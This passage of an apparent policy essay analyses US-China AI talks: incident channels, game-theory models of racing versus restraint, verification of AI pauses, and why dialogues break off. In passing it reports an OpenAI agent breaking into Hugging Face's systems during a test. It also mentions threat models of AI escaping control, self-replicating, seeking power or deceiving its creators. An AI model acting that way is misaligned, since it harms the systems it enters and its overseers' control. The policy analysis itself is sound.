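| No answer, from a government that usually answers | 10% | 40% | 73% |
| No answer, from a government that seldom answers | 70% | 80% | 43% |

The third row shows how slow reporting by companies makes evidence less convincing. If innocent governments often cannot get the evidence, far fewer of them will send it and attackers will make up a larger share of the senders, so even good evidence proves less. The last two rows show why a habit of answering is valuable. Silence is alarming when it comes from a government that normally replies, but it barely changes the original estimate of 40 per cent when the government often ignores calls.

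Good evidence is something an attacker would be reluctant to provide. The American company could give the exact time at which it would shut the agent down, and Chinese engineers could check whether the intrusion stopped at that moment. An attacker could do the same, but only by giving up the rest of the attack. This test would be weaker if the agent had already copied the data an attacker would want or left hidden software behind. The company could partly address this by listing every machine the agent had reached so that the Chinese engineers could inspect them.

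### Lies and exposed weaknesses

Semafor reports that some American sceptics think AI talks with China could backfire, and that even some supporters are wary of trusting Beijing. One worry about an incident channel is that an attacker would use it to buy time. A Chinese official could call a cyberattack an accident and ask the Americans to wait while the attackers moved deeper into the network. Governments have lied in official exchanges before, as Moscow did for a decade about the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

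The calculation suggests that such a lie need not do much damage. If every attacker would claim an accident, and 90 per cent of innocent governments would do so, the claim should move the estimated probability of an attack from 40 to about 43 per cent, so it should not reassure anyone. The danger is that officials who want to believe the message will relax too soon. They can protect themselves by letting a warning delay retaliation but never defence. Engineers can disconnect the affected machines and preserve the evidence while the other government investigates. Disconnecting a harmless agent usually means losing only some hours of service.

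A government caught lying will find it harder to explain a real accident later. That discourages lies in an ordinary dispute, but it would matter very little to a government about to start a war, so neither side should rely on an incident channel to detect a planned attack.

The risk of revealing weaknesses is harder to deal with. An American notice might show China that a model could break into a well-defended network, or that a company could not contain it. Similarly, if Beijing asks about an intrusion, Washington learns which of its operations the Chinese have detected.

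Senders can limit what a warning reveals by giving the time, the affected machines and the way to stop the agent, while withholding the model and most of the technical record. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. The sender could also provide a digital fingerprint of the full record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. If the two sides later agreed to let experts examine the record, the experts could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it since the message. The fingerprint would not prove that the sender had not falsified the record before sending the message.

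Helping the other side sometimes means giving something up. If the agent got in through a software flaw that nobody else knew about, the Chinese company would need to know about the flaw to repair it, but American intelligence agencies might want to keep using it. The channel's rules should settle in advance whether to disclose such flaws, at least when they affect power stations, hospitals and nuclear command systems, because officials who first argue about it during an incident will probably send their warning too late.

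## Whether talks can slow an arms race

An incident channel deals with accidents and misreadings, but it would leave two governments free to build more capable AI, or to put more weapons in orbit, as fast as they could. Whether talks can slow that kind of race depends largely on what each government would do if it were sure the other was holding back. A government that would also hold back needs reassurance, but one that would try to pull ahead needs incentives that reassurance does not provide.

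### Two situations that look alike

Suppose two states each decide whether to race or hold back on a dangerous technology. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them, and the other state faces the same choice.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 in the first situation, 5 in the second | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but their order matters. Mutual restraint saves money and avoids accidents, so it is worth more than a mutual race. The worst outcome for a state is to hold back while the other pulls ahead.

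Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*), or 4*p*, on average. In the first situation, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 50 per cent will race, but it will hold back if talks raise its estimate to 70 per cent.

In the second situation, if the other state holds back with probability *p*, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, and holding back is worth 4*p*. Holding back would be at least as good only if *p* were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. The state races even when it is certain that the other will hold back, because 5 is more than 4. Both states reason this way, so each gets 2 when it could have had 4. Talks can help only if they lead to measures that change the payoffs, such as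 inspections or penalties.

Game theorists call the first situation an assurance game or trust dilemma and the second a prisoner's dilemma. The security dilemma is usually closer to the first, since neither side wants a fight. But distrustful states race in both, so an outsider cannot tell which situation they are in by watching them build weapons.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It starts from the racers' premise that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it at home could override democratic checks. Winning alone is therefore worth less than it seems. The argument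 works only for governments that believe all this. A leader who thinks that engineers will keep control and that rivals will not dare attack can still see winning alone as the best outcome.

A government can move from the second situation to the first if it comes to believe that racing is dangerous. Suppose it decides that any race, by one state or both, carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster worth −5 to everyone. The expected payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 3, for a mutual race from 2 to 0.6, and for holding back alone from 0 to −1. Holding back then becomes the better choice when *p* reaches about 62 per cent. Talks that convinced both governments of the danger would therefore change the payoffs without a treaty.

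Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a fuller model, in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mainly on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning. If both think it bad enough, both pause without persuasion. If neither does, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Diplomacy matters most between these extremes, where both would prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will exploit it. In other cases, the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake, and reassuring the leader would not stop the laggard from racing.

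### When a promise is believable

Even in the first situation, saying "we will hold back" proves very little. A state that plans to race gets 3 if the other holds back and only 2 if the other races too, so it also wants to be trusted. Honest and dishonest governments would therefore say the same thing. Theorists call such statements cheap talk because there is no penalty for making or breaking them.

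Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals, which are actions that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to take. This works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. His main case is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without waiting for NATO to do the same. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have been much less willing to withdraw those tanks.

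An expensive signal does not by itself show that a state is honest. In the table, an honest state gains 2 by escaping a mutual race (from 2 to 4), while a state that intends to exploit the other's trust gains 3 (from 2 to 5). The exploiter would therefore pay any fee that the honest state would pay. A state can send a better signal by giving up something useful only for racing. If it dismantled equipment and so cut its payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3, it would no longer want to cheat a partner that held back, because mutual restraint would give it 4. This would be true whatever it had intended before.

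Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to a possible US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They identify two special difficulties. First, AI might shift power so much that today's penalties become trivial. A fine or a damaged reputation may not deter a government that expects permanent dominance, so an aggressive government could behave well until it had the technology. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may want more once they can get it.

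A public vow is also weaker than it looks. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the adversary is unsure that AI can bring such dominance and so needs only enough reassurance to make a preventive war look like the worse option.

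By these standards most AI promises so far are cheap talk. Neither president gave up anything by issuing the Lima statement on nuclear decisions, for example. A government would give up much more by leaving a large new data centre idle and letting foreign experts check every month that the chips were switched off. The loss would be greater for a government that was secretly racing than for one that had no urgent use for the chips. Even so, the inspections would not reveal a second, undisclosed data centre.

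### Enough inspection, but not too much

Unlike a promise, inspection can deter racing by changing the payoffs. In the second situation, racing alone is worth 5. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *d*, early enough for the other state to start racing as well. Both then get 2. Cheating a partner that holds back is now worth 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 4 from holding back too if *d* is more than 1/3. The partner is also better protected, since holding back alone is now worth 2*d* on average instead of 0.

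By the same comparison, a state should hold back when *p* is at least 2(1 − d)/(1 + d). With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the threshold is 2/3, as in the first situation. With an 80 per cent chance, it is about 22 per cent, so a state could cooperate with a rival it thoroughly distrusted.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their arms mainly because inspections can reveal more than cheating. An agreement needs enough openness to catch a violation, but the same openness may show the inspecting side which targets to hit or where the other side is weak. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than a state can safely allow.

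Their model implies that if inspection revealed nothing except violations, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make inspection as intrusive as necessary. On this view, the obstacle is the other secrets that inspection would expose, more than distrust itself.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. Washington took it as a sign of hidden weapons, and this misjudgement contributed to the 2003 war. Iraq had also deceived inspectors for years, so Washington had good reason to be suspicious.

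Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

The trade-off is mildest when the restricted item is large, slow to make and kept away from other secrets, and severe when it is small, looks civilian or sits on a military base. Satellites, laboratories and AI models differ on each of these points.

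| | What a rival can observe from outside | What a stricter check would require | What else the check might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Orbits and manoeuvres | Examining the payload before launch | How well a spy satellite can see or listen |
| Laboratories | Buildings and published research | Visits, samples and interviews | Commercial secrets and gaps in disease defences |
| AI models | Large data centres | Access to chips, training records and possibly the model itself | Model designs, customers' data and military work |

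Limits on how closely satellites may approach each other need no inspections, but a ban on weapons in orbit would run into the full trade-off between inspection and secrecy. Laboratories are harder to monitor, because outsiders see so little of them that even a modest agreement needs visits. The Trilateral process fits the theory well, as it produced visits to civilian sites but failed at the military ones, where there was most to hide.

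AI lies between the two. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing nuclear material, which is made at a few large plants, with a ban on building it into bombs, which workers could do quickly at any of many bases. A limit on computing power resembles the ban on production, and a limit on what a model can do resembles the ban on building bombs. Governments could probably verify the number of chips in a declared data centre long before they could verify that nobody was using the chips to train a better hacking model.

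Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want to restrict valuable civilian uses along with military ones. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI and separate from the wider economy, which would make verification easier. That looks doubtful now that the companies with the most advanced models also sell them to the public and run them on the same kinds of chips.

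Recent technical proposals try to ease the trade-off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and sensitive military installations, so that inspections expose less unrelated information. To find undeclared sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using infrared satellite images and suppliers' records, and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do. Most of these methods use existing technology. Monitoring every use of a finished model is harder. The most promising answer in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is to keep the model at a few guarded locations, but that would not work for models whose developers have already published the weights.

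### How long an AI pause could last

Detecting a violation helps only if the other side still has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much time each side would have if the United States and China agreed to stop improving their most advanced AI models. The test case is a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a pause from 2035 to 2040.

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from what the leader has already discovered. It has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. A leader that discovers cheating on the first day therefore has most of a year to react. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating in month 24 needs only 5.7 months to catch up.

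As the time to respond gets shorter, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the pause is worth. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. The pause can last 25.5 months if both sides do verified safety research during it, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Both are well short of the planned five years. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two sides have no reason to begin the pause.

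These dates depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact month. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets that Coe and Vaynman worry about, so the real limit could be tighter. But the deadline exists because both countries keep adding chips. An agreement that also capped the number of chips, which are among the easier things to count, would remove much of the problem.

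A related worry is that a state could expel the inspectors and resume racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that this is possible but argues that inspection would still make an agreement more stable, because a cheating state would find it harder to build a large lead before expelling the inspectors.

### The danger of knowing how close a rival is

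*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that openness about capabilities, which governments often treat as good in itself, could make a race more dangerous. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and it causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Enmity measures how bad each team considers a rival's success, and at an enmity of 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster.

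When all capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level only on the size of its lead, so this knowledge is dangerous when the race is close. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
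|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The first row shows the well-known result that risk rises as the teams learn more. In the second row, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill, full openness is safer than private knowledge. Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but governments cannot choose it because they know roughly how good their own laboratories are.

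The result depends on strong assumptions. The team with the best score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Each team sets its own safety level and cannot make agreements with the others. The teams also learn about capabilities, whereas governments in talks might exchange safety methods, which could make precautions easier to take.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the first of these assumptions and let luck affect who wins. They also add a measure of decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main example. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 per cent. In less decisive races public knowledge is safer,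 because states that discover a wide gap compete less hard, and those that find they are close have less to gain from cutting corners.

The missile race of the 1950s supports the case for openness, but only up to a point. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 Washington had learned that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles to its own 40. The build-up continued even so, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

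Whether talks can slow an AI race depends on whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. People who expect AI to take over AI research tend to think it would, since the leader's systems would then improve themselves faster than the rival's. If they are right, proof that China had caught up could make American companies less careful.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, use a different kind of model and reach a more favourable view of openness. Two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when this risk is low. When it is high, racing by both firms cannot last, although restraint can. In the middle range, both outcomes are stable, and the firms' expectations determine which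 one occurs. In one of their numerical examples, this range runs from a risk of 0.5 to 1, so at 0.9 the firms could either race or restrain themselves forever.

In that middle range, a firm holds back because it knows that if it raced ahead, its rival would do the same. If firms can hide their newest models for long enough before release, a firm that cheats can build a useful lead before anyone reacts, and firms stop holding back. News of a close rival can only frighten a side in the earlier models, where each side chooses once, but here it also deters cheating because each side can respond to the other. Fudenberg and Koh model companies but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

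This suggests that two governments should first agree what each will do if the other speeds up, and only then reveal exactly how close they are. If they disclose their capabilities without an agreement on restraint, they risk the outcome that Armstrong and colleagues warned about.

### Whether talks help a rival

American critics of AI talks with China have three main objections. The first is that China would use the talks to acquire know-how. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he saw a "likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft" and doubted that China was a trustworthy partner. The former officials whom Chow interviewed reply that Washington would also learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

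How much technical knowledge leaks through talks depends on the subject. A method for testing whether a model refuses to help build a biological weapon is of little use for training a better model. A method for drawing out a model's hidden hacking skills is riskier to share, because an attacker could use it. Some know-how is also worth giving away. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Americans would be safer if Kimi's developers learned how to fix that.

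Sharing can even be offered in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a bargain in which the laggard gives up a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works similarly, since states that forgo nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Such a bargain is far from current American policy, and Blumenthal would presumably see it as the outcome he fears.

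The second objection is that a slowdown would give China time to catch up. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which wrote that a moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Gan's calculation supports this objection if the United States pauses alone, since the follower then catches up within a year. The objection does not apply to a verified pause by both countries, which would preserve the gap for as long as it lasted, and still less to meetings where nobody agrees to slow down.

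Some Chinese commentators fear the opposite. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise. Chinese experts quoted in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, said the same of the whole American debate about slowing down. This fear is reasonable, because a joint pause would freeze an American lead. The two complaints cannot both be right about the same agreement, but either could be right about a badly designed one.

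The third objection is that a formal dialogue legitimizes China as an equal in deciding how the world should handle AI, a status Beijing can advertise to other countries. Bessent seemed to anticipate this complaint in May 2026 when, Semafor reports, he called the two countries the "AI superpowers" but insisted that America was still "the undisputed leader in the world". Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, gave the usual reply, that the two most powerful countries need some baseline relationship. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, also supported talks, so the disagreement does not follow party lines. Washington gives up little by acknowledging that there are two large AI powers, because that is true whether or not they meet.

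Supporters of talks disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want regular exchanges between government technical experts on a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Each government would adopt the precautions it found convincing, for its own reasons, without having to give anything up in return for what the other did.

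Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would go further, seeking agreements that place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities, while tightening export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are unrealistic until the two sides have built some trust.

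The narrow version is the best place to start, because it risks little and could be useful even if the race continues. It also avoids most of the three objections, since it involves no pause and no access to American models. But it is unlikely to slow the race directly. If racing alone is worth 5 to each government, both will still race under parallel action, perhaps with better safety tests.

Technical exchange could still help indirectly. Experts who compared evidence might convince both governments that the danger was greater than they had thought, which would make racing less attractive. They could also develop inspection methods before anyone needed them. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that American and Soviet specialists worked together on verification techniques during the Cold War. Thorbecke sets a similarly modest standard for success, that each side should see enough of the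 other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming "an excuse for reckless acceleration". That standard suits the first situation, where suspicion drives the race, much better than the second.

### Which situation the leaders think they are in

By September 2026, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's Washington summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two leaders' public statements give some clues about how each sees the race, although most of these statements don't commit them to anything.

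Trump has said that competitors find it hard to agree on guardrails, and he could be talking about trust. If he would accept limits but doubts that Xi would keep to them, he is in the first situation, and inspection or reassurance might move him. But his wish to preserve American leadership, which Bessent shares, suggests a third possibility. A government that expects to win may think a mutual race is worth 5 rather than 2. Even a perfectly enforced pause, worth 4, would leave it worse off, and the two sides would have nothing to negotiate until it became less confident or more afraid.

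Xi's language is more cooperative. In July, at an AI conference in Shanghai, he urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In Washington in September, he told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). These statements are equally consistent with a leader who would hold back if the other did and with one whose country is behind and would benefit if the Americans slowed down. Xiao, who supports the talks, concedes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for them.

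Some American company leaders sound more like players in the first situation. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Their companies have kept developing new models, as companies in the first situation would if each doubted that the others would slow down.

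On some subjects, neither government has much reason to race. Each wants to keep powerful models away from criminals whatever the other does, and each would want to keep its nuclear weapons under human control even if the other were reckless. Writing about the Lima statement, MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither side's policy depended on the other's acceptance. Agreement on such subjects is welcome, but it is weak evidence that talks can restrain competition.

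Better evidence would be a conditional offer by one president to slow a specific kind of AI development if the other did the same, and to accept at home the inspections he wanted abroad. Neither Trump nor Xi seems to have made such an offer publicly. A government that meant to cheat would have a lot to lose by making one, and the reply would show whether the other side was racing mainly out of distrust or because it preferred to race.

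## Why the channels break off and what keeps contact going

Talks between rivals usually end because one government cuts them off to punish the other, or because they achieve so little that nobody arranges another round. China cut off talks with the United States in 2022 and 2024, and the United States cut off talks with Russia in 2022. The US-China talks on AI lapsed after a single meeting in 2024.

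### Suspension as punishment

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. China claims Taiwan and regards such visits as support for Taiwanese independence. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight Chinese responses. China cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy, and meetings under a 1998 maritime agreement, at which officers review dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants.

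Of the talks on the list, the maritime meetings were the most clearly aimed at reducing risk. China cancelled them while its forces were exercising around Taiwan, when an accident was more likely than usual. The climate and drug talks had no connection with Taiwan, so Beijing presumably included them because Washington cared about them.

The July 2024 suspension was narrower. Chinese spokesman Lin Jian said China would "hold off" on a new round of arms control consultations because of American arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that China would maintain communication only if the United States respected its "core interests". Since the first round in November 2023, Washington had announced four arms packages for Taiwan worth just over $1 billion in total.

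The sales may have been partly a pretext for suspending the talks. China had already declined a second meeting by mid-May, before Washington announced the two packages of June 2024. The talks were already making no progress, so Beijing gave up very little by suspending them.

*Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain* (Bugos, 2022) reports that the US State Department suspended its strategic stability dialogue with Russia within two days of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The dialogue had begun to produce proposals for what might follow New START, and its working groups were meant to make progress between the main sessions. That June, Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, said Washington would need some sign of Russian good faith before it could consider resuming talks. Russia set almost the opposite condition. An official quoted in CGTN's *Russian foreign ministry says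 dialogue with U.S. on strategic stability formally 'frozen'* (2022) said talks could resume once Russia had completed its military operation.

| Suspension | What stopped | What continued | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States towards Russia, February 2022 | Strategic stability dialogue | Notices of missile launches and major exercises | A promise of a nuclear dialogue in November 2026, with no date |
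| China towards the United States, August 2022 | Three sets of military talks and five kinds of cooperation | Contact between the presidents | Climate talks after three months; the military talks between January and September 2024 |
| China towards the United States, July 2024 | Arms control consultations | Military talks and contact on AI | No known second round |

Washington and Moscow kept exchanging notices even after inspections had stopped. Inside Defense reports that the United States kept sending them under the 1988 launch agreement and a 1989 agreement on exercises, although it withheld other information about its missiles. A launch notice protects the sender as well as the recipient, because an unexplained launch could provoke a dangerous response. Withholding notices is therefore a poor way to punish the other government.

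### Delegations that do not match

The Geneva meeting on AI in May 2024 lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reports that an American official said beforehand that Washington wanted to exchange views on the technical risks and expected no particular deliverables. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe a mismatch and say it pulled the discussion towards politics and trade.

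The mismatch between the delegations probably had more to do with who led them and what instructions they had than with who else attended, since both sides brought at least some suitable people. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator alongside the diplomats. The American team included the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. Both accounts of the mismatch come from American analysts, and a Chinese official could reply that the Americans had avoided the subject that mattered most to Beijing.

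Watson's list includes no companies, although companies build the models. Governments have the power to make policy and manage crises, but much of the knowledge is outside government, which Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". When an OpenAI agent got into Hugging Face's systems during a test, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Diplomats discussing that incident would have needed engineers from the companies to explain what had failed and what had worked.

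Companies also make decisions that diplomats might want to bargain over. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the company's Mythos model. In June 2026 the US government itself restricted foreign access through an export control order.

Singer wants American developers to help officials prepare for talks, partly so that nobody accidentally reveals a trade or security secret. He adds that officials should remember that the companies have their own interests. A developer advising on which safety tests to share might, for example, favour the ones its own models pass.

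### Words that mean different things

The American and Chinese governments define an autonomous weapon differently. A Pentagon directive defines it as any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. In a 2018 paper for the UN-backed group on autonomous weapons, China listed characteristics that far fewer weapons would have, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A drone that chooses its own targets but can be recalled by an operator is autonomous under the American definition and probably not under the Chinese one. The two governments could therefore agree to ban autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether the ban covered any of their weapons.

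The term "strategic stability" caused a similar problem in July 2024, when the State Department said that China's suspension of arms control talks "undermines strategic stability". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), compiled by American experts, defines the phrase as a condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use force first. The Chinese usage includes respect for core interests, so in that sense it may have been the arms sales to Taiwan that undermined stability.

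A precisely defined term can still mislead people who have not read the definition. The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population or make half its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. For the United States, 20 per cent is nearly 70 million people. An epidemic that killed ten million Americans would fall short of that number, though almost any official would call it a catastrophe.

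Translation adds to the confusion. China's own English version of the 2022 countermeasures lists the cancelled item as the "Theater Commanders Talk", which sounds like a regular series, while the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022) translates it as a "phone call", suggesting a single conversation.

### What unofficial talks supply

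The longest-running attempt to define the terms used in military AI is a Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

The two teams publish parallel glossaries, in which each side gives its own definitions. They released the first in August 2024. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each then defined nine of them. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant quoted by China Daily, said the purpose was also to understand "why we define things differently". Negotiators can use the glossaries to learn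 before a meeting which words need explaining.

Participants said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that in the early rounds each team also wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explained that if each country thinks the other is ignoring the dangers, both have a reason to cut corners on safety. The memos gave each team some evidence that the other understood the dangers.

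Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed crisis scenarios that left out which country had caused the accident. In some in-person games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. This let them discuss an AI error that led towards war without having to defend their own governments.

The teams published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years, which Meserole thinks helped build trust. They met online during the pandemic and kept meeting through the two-year gap in official AI talks. Other experts also met during that gap. In December 2025, for example, Americans and Chinese discussed AI and nuclear energy in Vienna, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026).

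The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) mainly produce draft wording for governments. Four scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, started the series in 2023. Their Beijing statement proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The Venice statement of September 2024 urged states to prepare for emergencies and support research on verification (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024)). The 2026 London declaration warned that criminals and other non-state groups with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

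Governments can also obstruct unofficial contact. Under the White House's *Guidance on Scientific and Technological Cooperation with the Russian Federation* (2022), the United States wound down research partnerships with institutes linked to the Russian government after the invasion of Ukraine. Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to meet and may fear that attending a safety discussion will make later travel harder. She suggests meeting online or in third countries.

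### Whether the experts changed policy

Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue link it to the November 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said the experts had agreed on that principle before Biden and Xi endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and credited the glossary.

Influence is plausible, since Kahl had been a senior Pentagon official. But Washington had already made the same pledge and publicly urged China to match it, so the American side did not need the dialogue to think of the idea. No public document shows that Chinese leaders got it from the experts. The case that the AI safety scientists had influence is weaker still. The September 2026 texts on AI contain none of their red lines, and officials could have taken the idea of an incident channel from the nuclear hotlines.

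The Pugwash Conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957, have a longer record. British Pugwash (2025) says that a 1962 meeting produced the idea of sealed "black boxes" to monitor seismic activity, and that this meeting and later discussions influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The idea reached governments, since Khrushchev offered that December to accept three automatic seismic stations. But the treaty left out underground tests, which the boxes would have detected.

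The best-known claim concerns missile defence. American scientists argued that if one superpower built defences, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. They also argued that defences would give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis, because its defences would then have to stop only a weakened reply. Pugwash (2025) states that the Americans convinced Soviet scientists, who convinced their own leaders. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences.

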